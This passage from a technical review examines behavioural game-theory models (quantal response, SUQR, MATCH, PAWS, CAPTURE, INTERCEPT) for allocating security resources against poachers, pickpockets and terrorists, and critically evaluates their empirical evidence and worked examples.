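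| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH, β = 1 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | MATCH, β = 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The first row reverses the earlier result, and the next three suggest why. MATCH improved a great deal once it used the same model of how people choose. With both changes it nearly caught up, and a margin of five wins to three is too small to separate the two methods. A good model of the attacker seems to have mattered more than the choice between estimating how likely mistakes are and limiting the loss they can cause.

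The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The SUQR defence they faced still used the online workers' weights. It beat the perfect-rationality defence in all 22 structures, significantly in 19, but its average was higher than MATCH's in only 11. The weights were still useful for a very different group, but gave no clear advantage over MATCH, which needs no weights. In the 24-target game, refitting the weights to 388 choices from that game turned SUQR's modest lead into a large one.

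### What "more rational" means with three weights

Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 1 in the SUQR model. This does not limit the model, because doubling λ has the same effect as doubling all three weights, so only the products of λ and the weights can be estimated from data. With λ fixed, the overall size of the weights replaces it, and their proportions describe what the attacker cares about.

With expected payoff and a single λ, the experts come out slightly more rational than the online workers, at 0.91 against 0.77. They also earned more on average in 34 of 44 games. The SUQR weights give a less tidy picture:

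| Players | Coverage, w₁ | Reward, w₂ | Penalty, w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The experts put 12% more weight on coverage, 46% more on reward and 133% more on penalty than the online workers did in the same game, so no single multiplier converts one group's weights into the other's. The experts' weights predict about 21% for gate 6 and 18% for gate 7 in the maximin game, which at least puts the two in the right order. The online workers had the largest coverage weight of all in the 24-target game, but a harder game is unlikely to have made them more rational than intelligence officers.

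An attacker can also become more consistent and earn less. Suppose one gate is never guarded and offers a reward of 2, while another is guarded 30% of the time and offers a reward of 9. The penalty for being caught is −5 at both. The attacker's expected payoff is 2 at the first gate and 4.8 at the second. With the online workers' weights, the attacker picks the unguarded gate 59% of the time and earns 3.15 on average. Doubling every weight raises that share to 67% and lowers the average payoff to 2.91. As the weights grow without limit, the average approaches 2.

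Against a fixed defence, raising λ is guaranteed never to lower the attacker's expected payoff only when the attacker's choices follow expected payoff. Under SUQR, the attacker's expected payoff changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance of subjective utility Û_a and expected payoff U_a, which can be negative. Plotting payoffs against λ makes sense if the proportions between the SUQR weights are fixed, but as λ grows the attacker then approaches a best response under its subjective utility, which may not maximise its expected payoff.

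*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey by De Nittis and Trovò (2018), describes later experiments in which the fitted weight on coverage was positive, as if guards attracted attackers. Players actually avoided the most heavily guarded targets and chose among those with moderate or low coverage. A straight line in x_i fits that pattern badly, so the researchers replaced it with a curve.

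### Guarantees for wider classes of attackers

MATCH and several other defences use a condition on what the attacker might do instead of a prediction. A looser condition covers more attackers but usually guarantees the defender a lower payoff. *The Human Element*, a doctoral thesis (Pita 2012), shows this trade-off in one payoff structure of the pirate experiment, when players knew the guards' probabilities. The defence that assumed perfect rationality had a computed value of 0.39 points for the defender, and 12.5% of players chose a door that gave the defender at least that much. A defence that allowed any choice within a margin ε of the best had a computed value of −0.36, and 70% of players chose a door that gave at least that. Maximin had a computed value of −1.63, and every player chose a door that gave at least that.

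Jiang and colleagues proposed a condition between the last two. Their monotonic maximin defence assumes only that the attacker strikes a better target at least as often as a worse one, and it maximises the defender's worst-case payoff under that condition. A logit attacker satisfies the condition at every λ, and so does a population of attackers with different values of λ.

The worst case for a given coverage is easy to find once the targets are ranked by the attacker's payoff. Any attack pattern whose probabilities never rise down the ranking is a weighted average of simple patterns, in which the attacker chooses with equal probability among the best K targets. The worst case is therefore one of these simple patterns, and with n targets there are only n to check. Finding the best coverage is harder because the ranking depends on the coverage. With 10 targets, the exact computation took 446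 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for MATCH. A simplified version, which requires only that the attacker's best target is at least as likely to be attacked as any other, took 0.19 seconds.

In the three-target game, the defences compare as follows.

| Defence | Attackers it covers | Guaranteed payoff | Payoff at λ = 0.75 | Payoff at the worst target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Any | −4.38 | −4.38 | −4.38 |
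| Monotonic maximin | Those who strike better targets at least as often | −3.66 | −3.66 | −8.81 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | Any | −0.79 minus the attacker's shortfall | −1.02 | −5.93 |
| Margin ε = 2.5 | Those who stay within 2.5 points of the best target | 1.34 | −0.52 | −6.78 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.75 | Logit attackers with that λ | −0.35 | −0.35 | −6.55 |

Monotonic maximin earns −3.66 here against a logit attacker with any λ. This is the best possible guarantee under its monotonicity condition, but it is 3.3 points less than the defender could earn knowing that λ = 0.75. Coverage of the three targets is 37%, 53% and 10%, which makes targets 2 and 3 equally attractive to the attacker and leaves target 3 badly exposed. The guarantee depends on the attacker splitting attacks evenly between those two targets. The defender can avoid relying on an even split by making target 2 slightly more attractive,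 but an attacker who misjudges the coverage a little may still prefer target 3.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods in simulations against the worst attacker that their condition allows. With six targets, three guards and uncorrelated payoffs, monotonic maximin earned 0.37 on average. The best quantal response defence, with λ = 0.5, earned 0.10, and MATCH, maximin and the perfect-rationality defence all earned close to zero. This test favours monotonic maximin by design, so it shows how risky the other methods are but gives little indication of how they would do against people. The advantage shrank as the researchers added errors to the attacker's payoffs, and it disappears in zero-sum games, where monotonic maximin coincides with maximin.

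Human players don't always satisfy the condition either, since they preferred gate 6 to the better gate 7. *Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, 2014) offers a partial remedy. It gives each target a range of possible attacker payoffs and applies the ordering only when the lowest value for one target is at least the highest for another. With wide enough ranges, gates 6 and 7 would be unranked. If the ranges are so wide that no targets are ranked, the defence becomes maximin again.

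### Planning for a range of parameters

A defender who trusts the form of a model but not its parameters can plan for the worst values in a range. In a zero-sum game with a single λ, the defender's expected payoff from a fixed defence never increases as λ rises, so the worst value is always the highest, and the robust plan is the ordinary quantal response plan for that value. In Boston, that would have meant planning for λ = 4 instead of the 1.5 that gave the best average. In general-sum games, a moderately rational attacker can do the most damage, so the defender has to check the whole range.

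With SUQR, the range covers the model's weights. *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS* (Haskell, Kar and colleagues, 2014) took this approach for the US Coast Guard, which patrols the Gulf of Mexico against illegal fishing. The Coast Guard had some data on the fishing crews, but too little to fit a statistical model of how their behaviour varied.

*Addressing Scalability and Robustness in Security Games with Multiple Boundedly Rational Adversaries* (Brown, Haskell and Tambe, 2014) extended the method to complete patrol routes in a system called MIDAS. MIDAS takes a set of weight vectors learned from sightings of the boats, each representing one type of attacker, and finds the patrols with the highest payoff against whichever type does the most damage. In simulations with 10 to 80 types, planning for a single attacker with the average weights gave the lowest worst-case payoff of the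 three methods compared. The Coast Guard began live tests of MIDAS patrols in July 2014.

The drawback of this guarantee is that one extreme type can determine the whole plan, even if only a few crews behave that way. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe (2016), in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, object that the approach is too conservative and that estimating weights for each type still takes a lot of data. They use one model for the whole population and put an interval around the weight it gives each target, with wider intervals where data are scarce. The defender then plans for the worst combination of weights within those intervals.

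The earlier calculation, in which the logit rule was off by a factor of two at each target, is an example of such a worst case. The defender's payoff from the quantal response plan for λ = 0.75 fell from −0.35 to −2.23, which shows how much a defender can lose by treating the fitted weights as exact. Interval planning can also be conservative, because it allows for the errors at all targets going against the defender at once.

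## Fitting the model to poaching and street crime

Terrorist attacks on ports are too rare to fit a model to, but poaching leaves records because rangers log the snares they find, usually loops of wire that tighten around an animal. De Nittis and Trovò point out that poaching also differs in having many attackers, who attack often and so each spend less effort watching the patrols and planning any single attack. Mistakes should therefore be more common, and the defender can estimate them from real attacks.

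### Different weights for different poachers

*Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) introduced PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. PAWS divides the park into one-square-kilometre cells and treats each as a target. A cell is worth more to a poacher if it has many animals and lies close to a road.

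Earlier studies had fitted one set of SUQR weights, for coverage, reward and penalty, to everyone. Yang and colleagues fitted separate weights to each of about 760 laboratory players, who had made 25 to 30 choices each. On choices left out of the fitting, the model typically assigned a probability of 19% to the target the player picked when it used the shared weights, and 32% when it used the individual weights. Some of the spread in the individual weights must be estimation error, since 30 choices can't determine three weights precisely, but error alone would not have improved the predictions.

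A mixed population also makes the fitted λ unstable. Suppose half of the poachers have λ = 0.2, the other half have λ = 2, and each chooses between two cells. If the better cell is worth 0.5 points more, 63% of them choose it, the same share as if everyone had λ = 1.05. If it is worth 5 points more, 87% choose it, which matches λ = 0.37. The fitted value depends on the payoff gaps, so it will change when the defender moves the patrols, even if each poacher's λ stays the same.

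PAWS models the population of poachers as a normal distribution over the three weights. Rangers have two kinds of evidence for estimating this distribution. A captured poacher may confess to a series of snare sites, enough to estimate that person's weights, but captures are rare. Snares without a known owner are plentiful, but one snare can't determine three weights. If any weights make the chosen cell the most attractive, doubling them raises the likelihood, so the estimate grows without limit.

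The PAWS algorithm starts with the captured poachers and fits the normal distribution to their weights. It then draws sample poachers from this distribution and adjusts how much each one counts, within limits, until the predicted spread of snares matches the spread that rangers found as closely as possible. In simulations with 20 targets, 50 snares and three captures per round, using both captures and snares earned the defender more than using either alone, and all three versions beat the maximin defence. However, the simulated poachers came from the same kind of distribution that the algorithm assumes, and the study used no ranger records.

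### Learning from success and failure

PAWS also assumes that poachers' weights stay the same from month to month. Kar, Fang and colleagues tested several models against human players in *A Game of Thrones* (2015). Players on Mechanical Turk set a snare for a hippopotamus in a park of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger, and could see each cell's coverage, reward and penalty. The same people played five rounds over about two weeks. The defender played maximin in the first round, then refitted a model to the players' earlier choices before each new round.

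Of the players whose attack succeeded, 75% chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% of those who failed. Cells counted as similar if they were close in coverage, number of animals, penalty and distance. Success depended partly on luck, because the rangers' positions were drawn at random. But players who picked lightly guarded cells succeeded more often, and they may also have been more consistent to begin with, so the gap may overstate the effect of experience.

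The researchers built this pattern into a model called SHARP. For each kind of cell, they take successes minus failures, divide by the number of attacks, and average the result over the rounds. This gives a number A between −1 and 1, which adjusts the weights:

Û_a = (1 − d·A)·(w₁·f(x) + w₄·D) + (1 + d·A)·(w₂·φ + w₃·P_a)

Here φ is the number of animals, D is the distance from the poacher's starting point, and f(x) is a curve that replaces the raw coverage. The discount d rises from 1/4 after the first round to 1 after the fourth, so the defender trusts early results less. In one example, the utility of a cell where every attack had succeeded rises from −0.29 to 0.855 at d = 1/4, which roughly triples the odds that a poacher attacks it rather than a cell whose utility stays the same. A combines the results of all poachers, so the model does not track individuals.

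The defender earned more with SHARP than with the other models in every round. The early rounds mattered most. In one of the four parks, the defender's average payoff in round two was −5.26 with a SUQR model that included the curve f(x), −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. The population model that PAWS used did worst in both parks where the researchers tried it, perhaps because it fitted separate weights to each attack.

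The first round showed players only a few levels of coverage, so their choices gave little information about how they would react to other levels. More players would not have solved this problem in round two. A defender who refits λ every month has the same problem, and the fitted value may also change with the poachers' recent luck even when their ability to judge payoffs has not changed.

### Thieves in a metro system

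Street crime is often less planned than poaching. A pickpocket who sees an officer may give up and try another station. Abbasi, Short and colleagues studied such opportunists in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, using an online game rather than crime records. In the game, 167 people travelled between six metro stations collecting stars worth one cent each. Two officers patrolled three stations each. Players knew what share of the time an officer spent at each station but not where the officers were. A player who met an officer got no stars on that visit but faced no further penalty. After each visit, the game had a 10% chance of ending.

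The researchers fitted ten models to 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The table gives the results for seven. The error is the root-mean-square gap between predicted and actual shares of moves. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better.

| Model | Error | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 0.196 | – |
| Logit quantal response | 0.187 | 8,801 |
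| Power-rule quantal response | 0.180 | 8,748 |
| SUQR | 0.175 | 8,461 |
| SUQR, separate weights after meeting an officer | 0.170 | 8,443 |
| The same, with a probability curve | 0.164 | 8,364 |
| The same, with stars valued relative to the current station | 0.164 | 8,362 |

SUQR here uses each station's stars, coverage, distance and number of connections. The evidence that it predicted better than plain quantal response was modest (p = 0.07 in a test on the prediction errors), and was stronger when players who had just met an officer were given separate weights (p = 0.046). These players minded distance less, with a weight of −0.43 instead of −0.76, which may mean they wanted to get away.

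The case for adding prospect theory is weaker. The best model did not differ significantly from plain SUQR in the same test (p = 0.34). The AIC gap of about 100 points is large, but AIC treats every move as independent, and each of the 167 people made many moves.

The logit rule's λ was 0.36. Abbasi and colleagues call this extremely low because the scale runs from zero to infinity, but the size of λ depends on the units of reward. At λ = 0.36, a move worth four more stars in expected reward than another is about four times as likely to be chosen. The power rule makes the probability of a move proportional to U_a^λ, so doubling every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. It fitted slightly better than the logit rule in this game, where no payoff is negative.

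The probability curve has the form

f(x) = δ·x^γ / (δ·x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

In the version without relative rewards, δ = 3.4 and γ = 1.6, so players treated a 5% chance of meeting an officer as about 3%, a 30% chance as 47% and a 60% chance as 87%. Prospect theory predicts the reverse, that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The curves in the poaching game had the same S shape, but with the fitted values in one example from that study (δ = 2.2, γ = 2.4), players underweighted every probability below about 36%, compared with about 13% in the metro game.

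The S-shaped curve appeared in both experiments, so it is unlikely to be an accident, but it may not contradict prospect theory. SUQR adds f(x) as a separate term instead of multiplying the gains and losses by it, so the curve measures how strongly coverage deters people, whatever the reason. A player who ignores light patrols and avoids heavily patrolled stations would produce an S-shaped curve without misjudging any probabilities.

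### Snares that rangers miss

An online game records every choice, but rangers find only some of the snares, and they find more where they search more. This can make poachers look less careful than they are. Suppose poachers with λ = 1 choose between a lightly patrolled cell and a heavily patrolled one that is worth two points less to them. They put 88% of their snares in the lightly patrolled cell. If rangers find 20% of the snares there and 80% in the other cell, only 65% of the recorded snares come from the lightly patrolled cell, and fitting the model to those records gives λ = 0.31.

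If rangers missed the same share of snares everywhere, the proportion of recorded snares in each cell would not change, and the estimate of λ would be right on average. Uneven detection can make the estimate too high or too low. It is too high when rangers are better at finding snares in the cells that poachers prefer.

*CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) models both attacks and their detection. Each cell has its own probability of attack, which depends on current patrol coverage, whether poachers attacked the cell in the previous period, and features such as slope, habitat and distance to water. Because the model treats cells separately, rangers don't need to know how many poachers there are, whereas quantal response divides a given number of attacks among the targets. A second formula gives the chance that a patrol finds signs of an attack, which depends on the terrain.

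Because nobody observes the true attacks, the researchers fitted the model with expectation-maximisation. It estimates how likely an attack was in each cell given the records, refits the weights as if those estimates were data, and repeats until the weights stop changing.

Nguyen and colleagues used ranger records from Queen Elizabeth National Park for 2003 to 2014, covering more than 2,500 cells. They trained the models on four years at a time and tested them on the following year. They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For poaching of commercial animals such as elephants and hippos, CAPTURE averaged 0.75 and SUQR 0.58. For other animals, CAPTURE averaged 0.74 and SUQR 0.57. Without the link to earlier attacks, CAPTURE scored 0.71 for both groups, so poachers'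 habit of returning to the same places explains only a small part of CAPTURE's lead over SUQR.

For one type of poaching in one season of the year, the fitted weight on patrol coverage was −0.7 in 2011, −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. With these weights, ten percentage points more coverage would cut the odds of an attack by 7%, 16% and 82% respectively. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that patrols influenced poachers more in some years than in others.

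A change that large in one year seems more likely to come from the estimation. If the weights come from the same four-year windows as the tests, neighbouring estimates share three years of data. Patrols also deter attacks and reveal them, which affects the records in opposite ways, and the model has to separate these effects using only the recorded finds. Where coverage varies little, many combinations of deterrence and detection will fit almost equally well.

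### Decision trees on the same records

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues argued that models in the quantal response tradition were unsuited to these data. They first tried to improve CAPTURE in several ways and failed. Their alternative, INTERCEPT, combines five decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about a cell's features and past patrols. It flags a cell if at least three trees do. Some of the trees also account for whether neighbouring cells are likely targets.

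They compared 41 models on records from the same park, training on the years up to 2013 or 2014 and testing on the following year. Because a cell with no recorded snares may still have had some, they used a score that depends only on the known attacks and the number of cells flagged. The score is the square of the recall (the share of known attacked cells that the model flags) divided by the share of all cells flagged. A model that flags every cell scores 1.

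| Model | Score, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Score, 2015 | Recall, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 3.52 | 39% | 1.08 | 63% |
| CAPTURE, using only past patrols | 1.29 | 48% | 0.87 | 57% |
| INTERCEPT | 5.83 | 45% | 3.46 | 41% |

These scores imply that in 2015 CAPTURE flagged more than a third of the park and identified 63% of the attacked cells, while INTERCEPT flagged about 5% of the park and identified 41%. INTERCEPT's list is far more useful to rangers who can visit only a few places.

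The comparison put CAPTURE at a slight disadvantage. CAPTURE gives probabilities, and the researchers flagged every cell at or above its average probability, a threshold that may have been too low. But INTERCEPT also predicted what rangers would find better on a measure that considers all thresholds, scoring 0.45 against CAPTURE's 0.33 in 2014 and 0.49 against 0.29 in 2015. The researchers also removed about 10% of the data from the test sets because they contradicted the training data, which makes all the scores higher than they would be in use.

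The result is strong evidence that decision trees are better at finding likely poaching sites under the patrols a park already has. Planning new patrols also requires knowing where poachers will go when the rangers move. Quantal response models predict this by assuming how poachers respond to patrol coverage, but the unstable coverage weights give little reason to trust those predictions for this park. A decision tree can use patrol coverage as a feature, but it is trained on past patrols and may predict poorly for patrols unlike them.

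### Tests in the field

In INTERCEPT's first field test, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of about nine square kilometres each, which they had seldom visited and where the model predicted several attacks. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, an active wire snare and a cache of ten antelope snares. Kar and colleagues report ten times as many findings as the historical average. That average came from a period of few patrols in these areas, so part of the increase must come from more patrolling. The test also had no comparison area where the model predicted little poaching.

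*Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami 2017) reports a controlled test of a later model that combined decision trees with a spatial model. Rangers found more snares and snared animals in areas where the model predicted high poaching than where it predicted low poaching. In a December 2018 test in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, rangers found no poaching in the areas rated low-risk, although they searched them about as hard as the others. This is better evidence than INTERCEPT's test, because greater search effort can't explain the difference.

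Undetected snares remain a problem for all these models. Gholami, McCarthy and colleagues (2018) warn in *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data* that a record of no poaching may be wrong. PAWS later replaced its 2014 population model with machine-learning predictions. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (November 2020) reported that the latest version of SMART, software that rangers in parks around the world use to log their patrols, included PAWS.

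## Three numerical studies of city budgets, several attackers and a noisy defender

Poaching records and online games give one estimate of λ at a time, so researchers calculate or simulate payoffs to find out how they change over a range of λ. The meaning of the resulting curves depends on whether λ describes the attacker's rationality, the defender's, or the rationality that the defender assumes the attacker has.

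### Dividing a security budget among cities

The US government funds counter-terrorism measures in large cities through Urban Areas Security Initiative grants. *Modeling Multi-target Defender-attacker Games with Quantal Response Attack Strategies* (Zhang, Wang and Zhuang, 2021) studies games in which the defender divides resources among many targets and the attacker chooses between them by quantal response with parameter λ.

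They estimated λ from the grant figures and from the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks around the world. Any such estimate is probably rough, because attacks on American cities are rare and few of the attackers probably knew how the federal government divided the grants.

When the defender knows λ, the expected loss rises with λ and approaches the loss against a perfectly rational attacker. The best division of the money also approaches the best division against such an attacker.

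Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, divide the $675 million of grants for 2004 among 47 urban areas. The expected property loss from terrorism ranges from $413 million in New York to $0.2 million in Fresno. In one version of their model, an attack on a city that receives c million dollars succeeds with probability exp(−0.01·c), so each extra million dollars cuts the city's remaining expected loss by about 1%.

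Against a perfectly rational attacker, the best plan spends the whole budget on six cities, with $298 million for New York and $171 million for Chicago. This leaves a remaining loss of $20.9 million in each of the six, and an attack on any unprotected city would cause a smaller loss. In Shan and Zhuang's model, the attacker is either perfectly rational or ignores the defence completely. The expected loss when a logit attacker faces the same plan is as follows.

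| λ (per million dollars) | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 |
| 0.2 | 18.2 |
| 0.5 | 20.8 |
| Infinite | 20.9 |

No other division of the money does better at any of these values of λ. The six protected cities have equal remaining losses and equal chances of attack, so an extra million saves the same amount in each. It saves less in an unprotected city, which would lose less in an attack and is less likely to be attacked. In the two-target game the saving was larger at the richer target, so the best coverage depended on λ.

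The defender in this version therefore doesn't need to know λ. Zhang and colleagues found that the best division does change with λ, so their games must differ from this one, perhaps in how spending reduces the chance of a successful attack. How much a defender gains from estimating λ depends on such assumptions as well as on the attacker.

### When the defender is wrong about the attacker

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the four combinations of the true attacker and the attacker the defender believes it faces. The table shows their ranking beside figures from one of Shan and Zhuang's examples, in which the less rational attacker strikes New York or Chicago with equal probability, whatever the defence. That attacker does not follow quantal response, so the figures illustrate the ranking but come from a different model.

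| True attacker | Attacker the defender plans for | Ranking in Zhang and colleagues | Loss in Shan and Zhuang's example ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes | Makes mistakes | Lowest loss | 7.5 |
| Makes mistakes | Perfectly rational | Similar to the next row | 20.9 |
| Perfectly rational | Perfectly rational | The usual game-theoretic result | 20.9 |
| Perfectly rational | Makes mistakes | Highest loss | 57.0 |

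The defender does so badly in the last row because it expects attacks only on New York and Chicago and spends nothing elsewhere. A perfectly rational attacker then strikes San Francisco, where the loss is $57 million. Wrongly expecting mistakes costs the defender $36.1 million more than necessary, compared with $13.4 million for wrongly expecting perfect rationality. As in the two-target game, underestimating the attacker is the more expensive error.

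A government choosing between these two plans should plan for the perfectly rational attacker unless it thinks the chance of facing the other type is above 36.1/(36.1 + 13.4), or 73%. Shan and Zhuang report thresholds between 73% and 100% for the other cases they tried at this budget. With budgets up to $2 billion, the threshold was always above 58%.

The government could also hedge by choosing the best compromise between the two types. If it thinks they are equally likely, this lowers the expected loss to $20.5 million. Planning for the perfectly rational attacker gives $20.9 million, so hedging saves very little here.

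In the 47-city calculation, a defender who plans for a perfectly rational attacker loses nearly the full $20.9 million only if λ is about 0.5 or more, and loses much less against an erratic attacker. The similar losses in both rows of the table therefore suggest that, in Zhang and colleagues' model, either λ was already on the plateau or the defender's plan had made most cities about equally attractive.

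Zhang and colleagues also found that the quantal response model comes closer than the perfect-rationality model to the government's actual division of the grants, which were spread widely. In 2004 New York got 7% of the money, compared with 44% in the six-city plan, and each of the 47 areas got more than $6 million. This match is weak evidence about how terrorists choose. A defender who expects attackers to make mistakes has a reason to protect more places, but so does a politician with voters in many cities, and critics had long complained of "pork-barrel politics" in homeland security spending. The grant figures also went into the estimate of λ, which may explain part of the match.

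### Five attackers who get in each other's way

Smithline's *Quantal Response-Based Defense in One vs. Many Stackelberg Security Games* simulates one defender against five attackers on five targets. Each attacker weighs the reward, the risk of being caught and the number of other attackers at the same target. The defender doesn't know the weights.

After the defender chooses coverage, randomly chosen attackers take turns switching to the target with the highest payoff given what the others are doing. This continues until no attacker can gain more than 5 points by moving or 1,000 turns have passed. The procedure doesn't use λ, and it makes the attackers close to perfectly rational in every simulation.

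λ appears only in the defender's forecast of their choices. The defender treats it as uncertain, starts from a gamma distribution (a flexible distribution over positive numbers) and updates it from the attackers' results, within a fixed band. In the terms used so far, Smithline varies the assumed λ and leaves the true behaviour alone. The paper calls a low λ a sign of a less rational defender, but the defender optimises exactly in every band and only the forecast changes.

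Smithline ran 216,000 rounds in 20-round games and calculated how λ correlated with the defender's payoff and with the price of anarchy, which measures how much the attackers lose by not coordinating.

| Band for λ | Correlation with defender's payoff | Correlation with price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.81 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.21 | 0.30 |
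| 0.8 to 1 | −0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.13 |

This doesn't establish a plateau that begins at 0.2, because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far. The defender did about equally well in all the bands, so the correlation of 0.81 may go with a small gain. Both λ and the defender's payoff can also drift over the 20 rounds of a game, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

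The design gives λ little influence. In the defender's objective as the paper states it, the forecast affects only the crowding term, while the reward and penalty terms count every target in full, however unlikely an attack there is. The update is also weak because it multiplies λ by the attackers' total payoff, so a large positive total pushes λ towards the bottom of its band whether or not the attackers choose accurately.

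The price of anarchy stayed close to 3 in every band, so a coordinator could have earned the attackers about three times as much in total. Such a loss can occur even when no attacker makes a mistake. Suppose a target pays 10 points to a lone attacker but only 6 each to two attackers, and a second target pays 5. Two rational attackers both choose the first target, because 6 is more than 5, and earn 12 in total. A coordinator would send one to each target and earn 15. The price of anarchy is 15/12, or 1.25, and it would be the same at every λ, because the loss comes from crowding.

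The example also shows an error in the paper's theory. Smithline treats the attackers' total payoff as an exact potential, meaning that when one attacker switches targets, the total changes by exactly as much as that attacker's own payoff. But if one of the two attackers leaves the crowded target, that attacker loses 1 point and the total rises by 3. The proof omits the gain to the attacker who stays.

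Smithline's *Research* page lists a journal, conference or workshop for several other papers, but only Tufts University and the academic year 2023–2024 for this one. The simulations suggest that when several near-rational attackers compete, a defender's exact guess at λ may matter little. They provide no evidence about how payoffs change as attackers themselves become more rational.

### A defender who makes mistakes

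Both of these models have a defender who optimises without error. A security manager who divides a budget by judgement probably doesn't. In the simplest model of such a manager, each site has a value and a chance that an attack on it succeeds, which investment reduces. The attacker sees the investments and strikes the site with the highest expected loss. The defender chooses among the possible ways of dividing the budget by the logit rule:

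σ(x) = exp(−λ_d·C(x)) / Σ_y exp(−λ_d·C(y))

Here σ(x) is the probability of choosing division x, C(x) is the loss the attacker then inflicts, and λ_d is the defender's rationality parameter. The formula has a minus sign because the defender prefers lower losses. With one defender and a perfectly rational attacker, it already gives the quantal response equilibrium, because the attacker's reply to each division is fixed.

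Suppose there are two sites, worth 6 and 3 points, and three units of money, each of which halves the chance that an attack on its site succeeds. An attack on an unfunded site always succeeds. The best division puts two units on the first site and one on the second, which leaves 1.5 points at risk at each. The other three divisions leave up to 3, 3 and 6 points at risk at a single site.

| λ_d | Defender's expected loss | Loss as a multiple of the best possible |
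|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Infinite | 1.50 | 1 |

The last column gives the usual measure of inefficiency, the expected loss with errors divided by the loss without them. A higher λ_d lowers the defender's loss, whereas a higher λ for the attacker raises it in a zero-sum game. A graph of payoffs against "rationality" can therefore slope up or down, depending on whether the parameter describes the attacker or the defender. The curve flattens at high values of either parameter.

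Azim, Cason and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Human Decision-Making in Interdependent Security Games*, extend the idea to several defenders who each protect part of a connected system, such as a power grid. An attacker may have to pass through one defender's equipment to reach another's. If the easiest route to a control room has two steps, with success chances of 0.5 and 0.4, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2, and either defender can lower that probability by investing in security.

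The quantal response equilibrium is harder to find in this setting because each defender's costs depend on the others' noisy choices. Azim and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists. They measure inefficiency with an adapted price of anarchy, which compares the system's total cost with what a single planner could achieve. This measure includes inefficiency from self-interest as well as from errors, since a defender who considers only their own losses may spend too little on a step that protects everybody.

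Azim and colleagues report that the inefficiency grows exponentially with the defenders' budget. The two-site example suggests this does not mean that more money makes matters worse. In the next table, λ_d stays at 1 and the budget varies.

| Units of money | Best possible loss | Expected loss with λ_d = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.14 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.99 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.75 |
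| 7 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 2.38 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 3.41 |

The noisy defender loses less with every increase in the budget. The ratio of its loss to the best possible loss still rises, because the best possible loss halves at each step and the noisy defender's loss falls more slowly. With nine units, the best division and its neighbours differ by only 0.19 points, a difference that a defender with λ_d = 1 can barely detect. If managers respond to the relative sizes of payoffs, as the laboratory players seemed to, the inefficiency would grow more slowly than the model predicts.

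### Errors on both sides

Attackers and defenders can both be noisy, and their errors then affect each other. *Bilateral Conflict* (Holt and Palfrey, 2022) tested this in a laboratory game with people in both roles. The attacker chooses between two attacks while the defender chooses between two defences, each of which works better against one of the attacks. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff represents the chance that the attack succeeds.

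In one treatment, the first attack earns the attacker 2 points against the right defence and 8 against the wrong one. In another, it earns 6 and 12. The second attack earns 4 and 7 in both treatments. In the Nash equilibrium, attackers use the first attack exactly a third of the time in both treatments, even though it earns more in the second, because the defender guards against it more often (89% of the time instead of 44%) and cancels the improvement.

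If both players instead follow the logit rule with λ = 0.5, the attacker's equilibrium probability of using the first attack rises from 38% in the original game to 62% in the improved one. The defender still shifts towards the right defence, but not by enough to cancel the improvement. Holt and Palfrey prove that quantal response equilibrium predicts an increase at every positive λ, and their proof doesn't require the logit form.

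Their players used the improved attack more, which contradicted the Nash prediction. The researchers then treated the payoffs as unknown and estimated them from the players' choices. The logit equilibrium recovered the true payoffs accurately, but the Nash equilibrium did not. Assuming that both sides play perfectly could therefore badly mislead someone trying to infer what attackers want from records of past conflicts.

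Neither player in this experiment sees the other's choice before choosing, so the defender cannot commit to a strategy first. The result applies more to people who improvise a defence than to a computed schedule such as PROTECT's.

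## Decoys on a computer network

Someone who breaks into a computer network has to work out which machines are worth attacking, and the defender can add decoys, such as fake servers that record whoever accesses them. Choosing where to put the decoys is a security game with decoys instead of guards. Rahman and colleagues studied this game in August 2026. The two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites, so a more rational attacker may do the defender less harm.

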